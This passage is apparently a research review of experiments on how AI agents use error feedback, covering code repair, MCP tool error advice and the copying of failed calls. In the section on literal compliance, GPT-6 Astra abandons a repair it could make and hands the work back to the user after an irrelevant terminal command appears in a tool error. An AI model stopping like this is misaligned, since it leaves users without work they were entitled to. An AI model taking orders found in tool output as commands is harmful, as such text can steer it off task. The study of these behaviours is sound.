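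İşcan's choice of cases also put fresh sampling at a disadvantage, because eight fresh samples had already failed on every case, while nobody had tried repair. Fresh sampling still tied with the best repair condition.

### Facts about a program the model can see

The additional condition also helps explain why failed code alone did so badly. In this condition, an instruction said that the model's solution had failed, without giving details or showing the program. The results were not detectably different from those of fresh sampling (23 cases solved against 26, p = 0.36). But the model solved 15 more cases with the instruction alone than when the prompt also included the failed program (adjusted p = 0.0026). The harm therefore came from the failed program or from the length it added to the prompt.

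Verma's results suggest that the failed program itself, rather than the longer prompt, lowers success. Adding two solved programs from other problems had no detectable effect on success, and Verma could rule out effects larger than 3.5 points. Adding a model's own failed program lowered success by 6.1 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.9 points for one with 3 billion, probably because models tend to copy a failed program in the prompt.

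True facts made up for this harm, but they did not take the models any further than starting afresh. İşcan's totals also suggest something about how the facts worked:

| Cases solved | Without the failed program | With the failed program |
|---|---|---|
| Without facts | 26 | 8 |
| With facts | 15 | 26 |

The models solved fewer cases when given only the program or only the failed tests than when given an empty prompt. With both, they did as well as with the empty prompt. If the models had used the failed tests as extra examples of what the program should do, the tests should have helped even without the program. The pattern makes more sense if the models used the tests to find the fault in a program they could see.

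This is only suggestive, since İşcan did not plan to test the combination. By the same coin-toss calculation, the shortfall with facts alone has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The failure instruction also differed between prompts with and without code, although that seems to have had little effect.

### Where the advantage over the placebo disappeared

İşcan had found differences of 18 cases in an earlier run on the same 290 cases, and repeated the experiment with newly generated programs to confirm them. The repetition makes it unlikely that the differences were due to chance, but it doesn't show that they hold for other problems. To test that, İşcan used 60 more cases chosen in the same way. On these, fresh sampling and code plus facts each solved only one more case than failed code alone. Code plus facts did slightly worse than the placebo, solving one case that the placebo missed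 but missing three that it solved.

Four discordant pairs are too few to show a real reversal. If each pair were equally likely to favour the placebo or the real feedback, the placebo would come out at least this far ahead about 31% of the time. Still, the only check on new cases doesn't support the main finding about content.

The results also depended on how close the failed program was to being right. In the 159 cases where the best earlier program passed none of the public tests, code plus facts solved 8 fewer cases than fresh sampling. In the 109 cases where it passed at least a third of them, code plus facts solved 10 more. This makes sense, as seeing a few failed tests could help a model finish a nearly correct program but would be little use with one that is far from correct.

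İşcan noticed this split only afterwards, so he ran new experiments on 69 nearly correct cases. Code plus facts solved 6 more than fresh sampling (p = 0.073) but only 1 more than the placebo (p = 0.50). In a second experiment, the prompt contained a richer record of what the program had returned, what it should have returned and any exceptions. That version solved 3 more than fresh sampling and again only 1 more than its own placebo.

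İşcan takes these near-ties as a sign that rewriting the prompt can achieve little with a small model, however informative the content. A modest benefit from the content could also produce near-ties in a small sample. An advantage over the placebo as large as in the main experiment would be between three and four cases out of 69, which is hard to distinguish from an advantage of one. The first follow-up also implies that the placebo condition solved 5 more cases than fresh sampling, so showing the model a nearly correct program may help even with useless comments attached.

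Verma's results support that last point. Across six model configurations, showing the failed program did less harm as the model's first attempts improved, presumably because a better model's failed program is a better starting point for edits. The harm was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20.1% of problems at the first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 70.9%.

Verma seems to contradict İşcan on how much the facts in the feedback help. Real test output raised the solve rate by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over a bare notice of failure for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Verma calls the notice a placebo, but it came with the failed program and no filler text, so it is closest to İşcan's condition that showed only the failed code.

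The two results are compatible, though, because Verma's experiment included many easier problems. On MBPP+, İşcan's facts raised the number of solved cases from 1 to 6 with a model of the same family and size as Verma's smallest. Five more solved problems would be 1.3% of the 378 in Verma's experiment, which wasn't sensitive enough to detect even a 2.6-point difference.

All of this evidence comes from short Python problems and models with at most 7 billion parameters. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on much stronger agents. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) were given 200 real bugs from public software projects, and in one condition they could not run the project's code. This restriction changed the share of bugs fixed by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

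Lin and colleagues removed the feedback and had no placebo, so their result doesn't show whether the agents used the content of test failures when they saw them. The agents often had little failure content to use, and they finished 54% to 66% of the cases with a single edit. When they failed to repair a bug, their final program had usually passed the tests they chose to run (in 81% to 100% of failed repairs, depending on the agent and the set of bugs), so the last feedback they read reported success.

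## Correct and incorrect advice in tool errors

İşcan's placebo removed the information from a message but kept its form. Xu and Wu also tested wrong advice and advice that no agent in the experiment could follow. They used five recent OpenAI models that use tools, rather than small models that write short programs. Before the experiment, they examined what kind of advice real tool servers give.

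### What real error messages advise

Xu and Wu selected the 150 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars among those that had public source code, registered tools in a standard way and had been updated in the past year. They found the 3,001 messages by searching each server's code for up to 30 places where a failed tool sends text to the model. OpenAI's Codex agents then used a written codebook to label whether each message contained a next step and, if so, whether that step was right only under conditions the server can't observe.

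One such condition is whether the caller has a terminal. A coding agent can run commands, while a chat application connected to the same server may only be able to call the server's tools. Both send the same request, so the server can't return different advice to each. Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around web services built for human developers, and their error messages are written for someone with a developer's tools.

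Of the 949 next steps, 477 depended on the caller. The share was higher, 99 of 128, for errors about credentials, permissions and rate limits. Most of these steps required a configuration change (55), a web page (24) or a terminal command (13). For rate-limit errors, 20 of the 30 next steps were to wait and retry, and none of the 30 specified which call to repeat.

*The MCP Failure Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a smaller audit with similar findings. Rishabh Mehan caused 21 failures on 10 production MCP servers, and none of the results contained recovery guidance that an agent could execute.

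For credential errors alone, 62 of the 67 next steps required a configuration change, a web page or a terminal command. In 12 of those cases, from five servers, the server also had a tool that could have made the repair. Xu and Wu's experiment on expired logins reproduces this situation. In the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools couldn't have made the repair and would have been right to pass the advice on to the user.

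### Seven kinds of failure and six messages

The tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents use simulated services over several turns of conversation. Xu and Wu replayed each task with the benchmark's correct calls up to a chosen point, inserted a failing call, and saved the state so they could continue from the same transcript with different error messages. They made 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure.

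| Failure | How the call fails | Repair the environment accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | For example, the fuel tool receives "40 gallons" as text | The same call with a number |
| Missing required field | The call leaves out a required argument, such as a directory name | The call with the argument |
| Wrong tool | The arguments go to another tool of the same service | The intended tool with the same arguments |
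| Missing resource | The call contains an identifier that no resource has | The call with the right identifier |
| Expired credentials | The service has no logged-in session, although the agent logged in earlier | Logging in with the earlier details, then the call |
| Missing permission | The session is still logged in, but the service rejects this one tool | Logging in again with the earlier details, then the call |
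| Rate limit | The service rejects the call before it takes effect | The same call again, which succeeds at once |

Each scenario had six messages. These are the ones for the expired login in which the agent was trying to create a support ticket:

| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| Bare notice | Operation failed. |
| Cause | create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists. |
| Correct step, first wording | The cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." |
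| Correct step, second wording | The cause, then "Call ticket_login first." |
| Wrong step the agent can carry out | The cause, then "Call close_ticket first." |
| Wrong step the agent can't carry out | The cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" |

The terminal command is a real one from the survey. It belongs to a server for Reddit, so it is unrelated to the ticket service.

The five models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (the largest of the GPT-6 models) and GPT-6 Luna (the smallest). Each model ran three times on every message in every scenario, for a total of 5 × 168 × 6 × 3 = 15,120 trials. The agents had the task's tools but no terminal, browser or clock. A trial ended when the agent finished its turn or had made eight tool calls.

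A trial counted as a recovery only if it left every simulated service in the state that the benchmark's correct calls would have produced. An agent that created the ticket but also closed another one would therefore fail. Xu and Wu calculated their confidence intervals by resampling scenarios rather than individual trials, which avoids the problem with Krishnamurthi and Flatt's significance test.

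### When the agent could see the fault in the call

Averaged over the five models, the agents recovered in the following percentages of trials:

| Failure | Bare notice | Cause | Wrong step, possible | Wrong step, impossible | Correct step, first wording | Correct step, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
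| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 81 | 45 | 84 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 66 | 8 | 6 | 88 |

In the first four rows, the agents had the list of tools and the user's request, so they could find and correct the mistake by comparing the failed call with both. No message in these rows changed recovery by more than four points compared with "Operation failed.", and the largest change was a small drop after a message that correctly stated the cause. Similarly, in the compiler experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little from detailed type errors when the programs had informative names.

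The bad advice in these rows is more interesting than the good advice because it tests whether agents follow whatever the text names, one of the four response patterns set out at the start. An agent that did so should have done worse when the advice named a wrong step, and might have given up when it named an impossible one. The agents did neither, so they either ignored the advice or gave it less weight than what they could see in the call.

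Recovery doesn't show which of these two explanations is right. It also doesn't show whether an agent took a harmless detour first, because only the final state counts. The faults may also have been unusually easy to spot, because Xu and Wu wrote the failing calls themselves. A model that finds "40 gallons" in the transcript where the tool needs a number might not have made that mistake itself.

### Expired logins

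The last three failures have causes outside the call. For example, a correct request to create a ticket fails if the session has lapsed, so the agent needs evidence beyond the request itself to know what happened.

When a login had expired, stating the cause in the error message raised recovery from 61% to 82%. Also naming the login tool raised it only to 84%, so the models could usually find the tool from "no authenticated session exists" alone. Naming the tool did reduce the number of tool calls GPT-6 Astra made. It recovered in 75% of trials with either message, but made 2.78 calls per trial when told only the cause and 1.99 when also told which tool to use.

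The agents recovered quite often even after the message "Operation failed." They may have repeated the call and learned more from a second failure, since the experimental message appeared only after the first failed call.

When the error message advised a wrong step that the agent could carry out, such as "Call close_ticket first.", recovery was 81%, almost the same as when the message gave only the cause. Xu and Wu write that the agents carried out steps that named one of their tools, so this result doesn't show that the agents recognized the advice as wrong. The researchers recorded whether each agent called the tool named in a wrong step, but their paper doesn't give the counts.

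Both accounts can be true. A ticket service without a session would probably reject `close_ticket` as well, and the agent could then log in after one wasted call. If the wrong step had taken effect, the trial would have failed unless the agent undid the change to the ticket. So the 81% shows that the bad advice rarely did lasting damage, but not how often the agents followed it.

Advice to run a terminal command cut recovery to 45%, doing much more harm than advice that was wrong but possible to follow. One explanation is that the agent can test a wrong step by calling the tool, and then use the new result to decide what to do next. It can't test a command without a terminal, and if it writes to the user instead, its turn ends.

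The results for rate limits fit this explanation. Advice to call the wrong tool raised recovery from 5% to 66%. Xu and Wu report that the agents repeated the failed call even though the advice named a different tool. Apparently any instruction to call a tool could keep them from stopping, and they only needed to repeat the call to recover. When permissions were missing, the same kind of advice left recovery at 0%, because the agents had to log in and the advice didn't mention that.

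### Deleting the advice before the agent reads it

If the terminal command causes the harm, deleting it from the message should prevent the harm. Xu and Wu tested this on expired logins with a short prompt that told GPT-6 Luna to remove every sentence about what to do next, keep every sentence about what went wrong, and add nothing. Luna filtered the 96 messages that contained a next step (four for each of the 24 scenarios). Each of the five agent models then continued from each filtered message three times, for another 1,440 trials.

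For the messages that had contained the command, recovery rose by 37.5 points (95% interval 26.9 to 47.8), back to 82%. Where Luna had removed a correct step, recovery fell by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

Luna reduced all 96 messages to exactly the cause statement. The agents therefore read the same text as in the original cause condition, so any difference in their recovery had to be due to chance. The test shows that a cheap model can reliably delete the advice. It also provides a second run of the cause condition, which is useful for checking another of Xu and Wu's findings, that the command does more harm to more capable models.

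| Recovery on expired logins (%) | Cause, first run | Cause, second run (command deleted) | Login tool named | Terminal command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 86 | 85 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 89 | 89 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 76 | 82 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 75 | 75 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 85 | 88 | 57 |

With the command, GPT-6 Astra lost 69 points measured against either the first or the second run. The other four models were about equally affected when measured against the second run: GPT-5.5 lost 28 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 32, GPT-6 Sol 30 and the small GPT-6 Luna 28. Against the first run, they lost 18, 35, 39 and 26 points respectively, which makes the losses appear to increase steadily with capability. The differences among these four are larger against the first run mainly because GPT-5.5 gained 10 points and GPT-6 Sol lost 9 between the two runs, with no change in the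 text.

Astra differs from the other models whichever baseline is used. Xu and Wu estimate that its loss was 51 points larger than GPT-5.5's, with an interval from 29 to 72, which is far too large a difference to be chance. But one unusual model among five from the same company doesn't establish a trend. Astra also didn't stand out on rate limits. After the message "Wait before retrying.", it recovered in 11% of trials, slightly more often than any of the other models.

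Astra's other three figures are all exactly 75%, each with an interval from 58% to 92%. These values fit a pattern in which Astra always recovered in 18 of the scenarios and never in the other six. If that is what happened, the wording had little to do with its failures in those six, and the command prevented recovery in nearly all of the 18.

The filter is less precise on real messages. The next step can be separated from the cause in 764 of the surveyed messages. The same prompt removed the step from 752 of them but left the rest word for word in only 548. Running it on all 949 messages with a next step cost nine cents. The filter would be unsuitable for permission errors and rate limits, because agents that received only the cause hardly ever recovered from them.

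### Should stopping count as a failure?

When agents received only the cause of a permission error or a rate limit, they ended the turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. They recovered in 0% of the permission error trials and 5% of the rate limit trials. These rates are among the worst in the experiment, but ending the turn may have been good behaviour.

In the permission error, the session is still logged in, but the service refuses one tool. Logging in again with the same details restores the permission in the simulation, but an agent has little reason to expect that. Outside the simulation, the refusal could be deliberate, in which case the agent should tell the user, as in Woo and colleagues' classification. Xu and Wu themselves note that stopping is consistent with how HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, treats forbidden requests (status code 403) and requests over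 the limit (429). The agents recovered in only 53% of trials even when the message named the login tool, perhaps because some did not expect a second login to help.

For rate limits, the scoring favours agents that don't know about the limit and try again. The agents that did know had no clock and no way to wait, so reporting to the user was a reasonable choice.

Whether or not stopping was right, the drop in recovery from 59% after the bare notice to 5% after the message giving the cause is some of the best evidence in the study that agents use what a message says. An agent that reacted only to the fact of failure would have behaved the same way after both messages. Recovery is one possible outcome of the rest of the episode, so the 54-point difference means that the total variation distance between the agents' behaviour after the two messages must average at least 0.54. This distance is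 measured over the whole remaining episode, not just the next action.

The scoring also has some justification. A rate limit is temporary, and the service had rejected the call before it took effect, so one more attempt was safe. A user would probably prefer an agent that tried once more before reporting back. The message "Wait before retrying." explicitly mentions retrying, yet the agent made an average of only 0.37 further tool calls per trial after it, so it made none in at least 63% of trials.

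The version that named the call, such as "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again.", raised recovery to 88%. The agents still had no way to wait, so they just repeated the call, which succeeded because the simulated service enforced no delay. A model thinking at high effort may take a few seconds anyway, which could be long enough for some real services. Others would refuse the call again, so the 88% is probably optimistic.

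This defence of stopping doesn't apply to expired logins. When the error message gave only the cause, the same five models logged in again and recovered in 82% of trials, so they evidently don't generally refuse to log in again. Adding the command to the message made them stop more often, although the service, tools and login details were the same.

### Literal compliance and deference

Xu and Wu call this behaviour literal compliance. The agent can't carry out a suggested step, so it gives up on a repair its own tools could make. Astra made no repair in 68 of its 72 trials with the terminal command. In 48 of these, its final message left the repair to the user by asking them to sign in or reconnect, explaining that the service needed authentication, or pointing to the command, even though the login tool was on Astra's tool list throughout.

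Xu and Wu connect this to OpenAI's description of the model. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it pause early. According to the guide, Astra is also more likely to ask the user a question where earlier models made an assumption. Provencher similarly writes in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that Astra takes boundaries seriously and may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue.

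These descriptions include two tendencies, sensitivity to written instructions and readiness to hand work back. Readiness to hand work back can't explain the result alone. After the cause statement without advice, Astra ended 25% of trials without a repair, and GPT-5.5 ended 24%. Astra handed the work back far more often only when the command was present.

Xu and Wu expect the problem to spread as other models give more weight to instructions. They cite Anthropic's statement in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that guidance written for older models is often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5. But they didn't test any of Anthropic's models, and advice to developers about their own prompts is only indirect evidence about error messages.

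A more charitable explanation is that the agent defers to the tool's author, who presumably knows how to log in to the service. If the author recommends a terminal command, the login tool may not be enough. Xu and Wu's survey gives this some support, since in 50 of the 62 credential messages that required something outside the server's tools, the server had no tool for the repair. An agent that believed such messages would usually be right.

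OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. The first version of the Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, explicitly required models to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information by default. Under a rule like that, an agent shouldn't obey an error message just because it contains an order, but it can still learn from the message that the service expects people to log in from a terminal.

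This inference is weak, however, in Xu and Wu's scenarios. The agent had a login tool, and the transcript showed that it had logged in to the same service earlier in the conversation. The command named a program for Reddit, which a ticket service's developer would have no reason to recommend. An agent might have consulted the user because it found the message suspicious. But trying the login first would have taken one call, and the agent could still have asked if the login failed.

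Literal compliance doesn't easily explain other results in the table. Agents told to take an impossible step after a malformed call corrected the call anyway in 81% to 98% of trials, depending on the fault. Agents told to use the wrong tool after a rate limit repeated a call the message hadn't named. Advice seems to have the most influence when the agent can't see the fault for itself, and it does the most harm when the agent also can't test the advice. This explanation fits the results better than a general habit of obedience, but it leaves open whether Astra took the command as an order or as information about how the service works.

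Stopping was a mistake on either interpretation, by the standard OpenAI published a month after the experiment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to understand what people intend and to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The user in these scenarios wanted a ticket and had already let the agent log in to create one.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the command and changing what the agent knows about the command's source, for instance by adding that the suggestion was generated automatically and may not apply to this service. An agent that had been deferring to the author's knowledge should then log in. If it still stopped, literal compliance would be the better explanation. A related test would move the same error to another part of the conversation, because a text's position can also affect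 who the model thinks wrote it.

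## Repeating the call that just failed

Xu and Wu changed the error message but always left the failed call in the transcript. Language models tend to repeat recent text, so the failed call could make a repeat more likely while the error message makes it less likely. In August 2026, Gumaan measured the two effects separately in small models.

### Corrective gain

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms, which are measured in nats if they are natural logarithms. A rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, and a rise of 10 nats multiplies it by about 22,000.

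Gumaan defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

where a is the failed call, C is the transcript before it and o is the error message. Both terms measure the same call, first before the attempt and then after the harness has recorded the call and its error. If G is positive, the record made the call less likely, as it should. If G is negative, the record made the call more likely.

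The tests took place in a simulated office with twelve tools for things such as files, contacts and calendar events. Each test item stopped a task partway and inserted a faulty call with its error message. Gumaan made the faulty calls by breaking correct ones. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` could become `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, which names a tool that doesn't exist. The fault was always in the call, so repeating it could never help. All the models were tested on calls made this way, and Gumaan read the probabilities directly from each model instead of sampling its actions.

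### A neutral message and a false one

A negative gain could come from the copy of the call or from the error message. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded.", which leaves the call in the transcript but gives no information about the outcome. The gain then splits into two terms:

copying = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral))

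The copying term is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the meaning term is the further effect of reporting that it failed. Their sum is −G, the total rise in the call's log-probability, because the neutral condition cancels out.

For SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, the copying term was 16.08 nats and the meaning term was 2.54, for a total of 18.62. That increase multiplies a call's probability by about 120 million, which would raise a one-in-a-billion chance to 12%. The meaning term should be negative if the error message discourages the call. Here it was positive, perhaps because the message mentions the tool and the faulty argument again.

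A model might take "Call recorded." as a sign of success, so Gumaan also used a message that falsely reported success. With that message as the reference, copying accounted for 17.80 nats and reporting failure for 0.82, which again add up to 18.62.

A small meaning term doesn't show that a model failed to read the error. An agent has no reason to repeat a call that either worked or was faulty, so even a model that understood both messages could have a meaning term near zero. The large copying term is more informative because it means the call became much more likely even when nothing in the transcript gave a reason to repeat it.

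### Results for six models

| Model | Copying (nats) | Meaning (nats) | Total (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 23.92 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 18.62 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 13.91 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 21.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
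| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 12.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 13.91 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | 14.50 | 2.84 | 17.38 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

(For Qwen3 and Llama the two terms don't quite add up to the total, presumably because some items lack a score for one of the messages.)

The gain was negative for all six models, and copying accounted for 83% of the average effect. The repeat probability in the table is the failed call's share of the combined probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, it rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The last column gives the share of items on which a model would repeat the failed call token for token under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. This share was zero for every model before the failure was in the transcript.

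Exact repeats averaged 19%, almost entirely because of the three SmolLM2 models. The failed call also became much more likely for Qwen3 and Llama, but it never became their most likely call.

Copying raises the probability of anything that resembles the copied text, including the correct call, which usually differs from the faulty one in a single name or value. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average. The faulty call's rose by 13 nats more, so the faulty call became more likely relative to the correct one.

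Gumaan found the same pattern with three of the models on broken Python programs, using the Python interpreter's errors. The total effect averaged 73.55 nats, but programs have many more tokens than tool calls, and the effect per token was about 1 nat in both settings. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term was −0.67 nats and the copying term was 71.02 nats. The meaning of the interpreter's message therefore made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

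Within the SmolLM2 family, the total effect fell from 23.92 to 13.91 nats as the models grew, and nearly all of the fall was in copying. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan is right not to treat it as a prediction.

### Rewording the message and removing the call

If models repeat a failed call mainly because the record contains a copy of it, removing that copy should make repetition much less likely, while rewording the error should have little effect. Gumaan tested this on two models. The table shows the change in the failed call's log-probability compared with the standard record, so negative numbers mean the model became less likely to repeat the call.

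| Change to the transcript | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Fuller error message with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Failure placed before the successful steps | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| The same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
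| A different call's failure instead | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| Description of the failure without the call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
| A bare note that attempt 1 failed | −24.23 | −13.01 |

Shorter and fuller error messages had no detectable effect on how likely the model was to repeat the failed call, even though the fuller message named the argument the model should have used. These figures cover only the failed call, so the hint could still have made the correct call more likely.

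Python errors often quote the faulty line. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.71 nats on average, but the effect is clear only for SmolLM2-135M. Further failures of the same call added to the effect, though much less than the first failure did.

Most of the effect disappeared when Gumaan instead recorded a different call's failure and that call's error message. This control tests whether any failure in the transcript makes any plausible call more likely. The other call was a different broken version of the same correct call, so it shared most of its text with the call Gumaan was measuring. The control therefore probably understates how much the effect depends on the exact call.

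The description left out the call but kept the diagnosis, for example that the first attempt used `find_contact` and failed because of an unrecognised argument name. It removed 76% of the effect across all six models. The bare note, which contained no diagnosis, worked slightly better on the two models that Gumaan tested it on, so the benefit came from removing the call and not from a well-written description.

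Another control tests the effect of length, since "Call recorded." is shorter than a typical error message. With a neutral message padded to the same length, the copying term was 16.64 nats instead of 14.50, and the meaning term was 2.43 instead of 2.84. Gumaan concludes that length accounted for most of the meaning term, but the term fell by only about a seventh. The choice of neutral message can't change the sum of the two terms, yet the sums differ, so the two pairs of numbers evidently come from different sets of items. The copying term is large in both.

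### Faulty calls the models would not have made

A call's probability can rise by 17 nats only if it started extremely low. No probability can exceed 1, so a call that starts at 0.3 can rise by at most 1.2 nats (−ln 0.3). Gumaan's inserted calls started far lower, and the rise was larger for the stranger ones. For SmolLM2-360M, it was 43.0 nats when the faulty call was a write to a read-only file such as `system/config.ini`, 21.9 when it was a lookup of a nonexistent contact, and 11.2 when an argument had the wrong type.

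When an agent makes its own mistake, it has just chosen the failed call, so that call was probably already quite likely. The inserted calls show that small models copy from the transcript, but not whether recording a failure makes an agent more or less likely to repeat its own mistakes.

### When the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The repeat rate is the share of failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failed action in the same episode. An episode counted as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and ran out of steps.

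| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved (of 24) | Repeat rate | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Standard record plus "do not repeat" | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Description without the call | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Failure deleted | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Standard record, repeats blocked | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Description, repeats blocked | 8 | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed call and its error gave by far the highest repeat rate. With greedy decoding, the same transcript always leads to the same action. The harness would normally add the failed call and its error to the transcript. If it deletes them, the agent reads the same transcript again and makes the same call until it runs out of steps. An agent that succeeds once and then fails five times in the same way has a repeat rate of 4 out of 5, because the first failure isn't a repeat. So 80% is close to the highest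 possible rate in six steps.

This result also changes how we should read the main finding. The agent repeated its failed call 80% of the time when the failure was deleted, and 31% of the time when the standard record was kept. Recording the failure therefore made this model less likely to repeat its own mistakes. The finding for inserted calls is consistent with this, because those calls started out almost impossible and became fairly likely, while the model's own failed calls started as its first choice and could only become less likely.

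The drop doesn't prove that the agent used the error message, because any extra text might change a greedy model's next action. Gumaan could have tested this by adding "Call recorded." after the agent's own failures, but used that neutral message only with inserted calls.

The harness blocked repeats by comparing what the model was writing with its earlier failed calls. If the model had written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness prevented it from writing that token. The model could still write a similar call with a different ending. Blocking lowered the repeat rate by 23 points (95% interval 10 to 38), but the agent still solved only 10 tasks.

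One episode shows why. The agent had converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the answer with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the tool could not parse. With the standard record, it made the same call five times. With repeats blocked, it kept the faulty part and added an extra argument containing pieces of the error message. It was still copying from the transcript, just from a different place. In the same episode, the description didn't help at all, and the agent again made the identical call five times. The model seems not to have known what else to write. (Agents trying to open a mechanical lockbox, in an experiment covered later, also fell into loops.)

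Besides repeating failed calls, this model wrote a sentence in 18% of its actions when it should have called a tool, for instance announcing that it had cancelled a meeting.

When instructed not to repeat failed calls, the agent solved four more tasks, a gain of 17 points (interval 4 to 33), but how often it repeated them didn't clearly change. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The paper's later discussion says that the description raised success and that the instruction increased repetition, but the results in the table show neither.

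### Retrying from a clean context

Deleting a failure before trying again is nonetheless a common recommendation. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, supports it with a mathematical model. An agent attempts a task of T steps and succeeds only if every step succeeds. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ once the context contains a failed attempt. The chance of completing the task in one attempt is p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T in a contaminated one. The chance of success within K attempts is

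1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

if failed attempts stay in the context, and

1 − (1 − p₀)^K

if the agent clears them. Since p₁ is smaller than p₀ by assumption, clearing the context always helps.

Yang fits the model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent. Verdent fixed 76.1% of a set of real software bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts should have fixed 98.6%. To match the 81.2%, p₁ has to be 0.113. If we assume eight steps per attempt, a step is 7.1 times as likely to fail after a failed attempt as before one. With a single step, the ratio would be 3.7.

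The model has a free parameter for each of the two success rates, so its close fit isn't evidence of contamination. Differences in difficulty between bugs could explain the same figures. Verdent's results would look the same without contamination if it could fix 81.2% of the bugs, succeeded on about 94% of its attempts at those and never fixed the others. Yang gives this explanation for two other agents, whose retries did start from a clean context. One of them, USEagent, went from 33.2% on the first attempt to 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%.

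Yang's model also assumes that every clean attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This assumption fails under greedy decoding, because the same context produces the same attempt. When a model samples its tokens at random, clearing the context can work well, as fresh sampling did in İşcan's experiment. Gumaan concludes that a greedy agent's context must change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call to it.

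### Larger models

Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying result has not been shown at frontier scale. Larger models provide some indirect evidence, but none of it separates the effect of copying from the effect of meaning.

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on scientific problems with 1,780 tools. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5. They used 6,617 errors to calculate four measures that separate changing an action from fixing the problem.

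| Measure | Definition | Median across models |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After an error, the next action differs from the failed one | 32.9% |
| Tuning | When the agent changes its action but keeps the same tool, the new action succeeds | 6.6% |
| Switching | When the agent changes to a different tool, the new action succeeds | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | After an error, the agent does not make the identical call and fail again | 35.7% |

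By these definitions, the median model repeated the failed action exactly after about two-thirds of its errors. The models sampled their tokens with some randomness, so greedy decoding can't explain the repeats. When an agent changed its action, the new one usually failed too, so a low repeat rate would not have shown that the agent understood the error.

Shen and colleagues infer that models ignore most error signals. But they didn't vary the error messages, and a model that copies its last call may have read the message but been influenced more by the call itself. Long loops also weigh heavily in these measures, because an agent could make up to 50 rounds of tool calls and one stuck episode could contribute dozens of errors.

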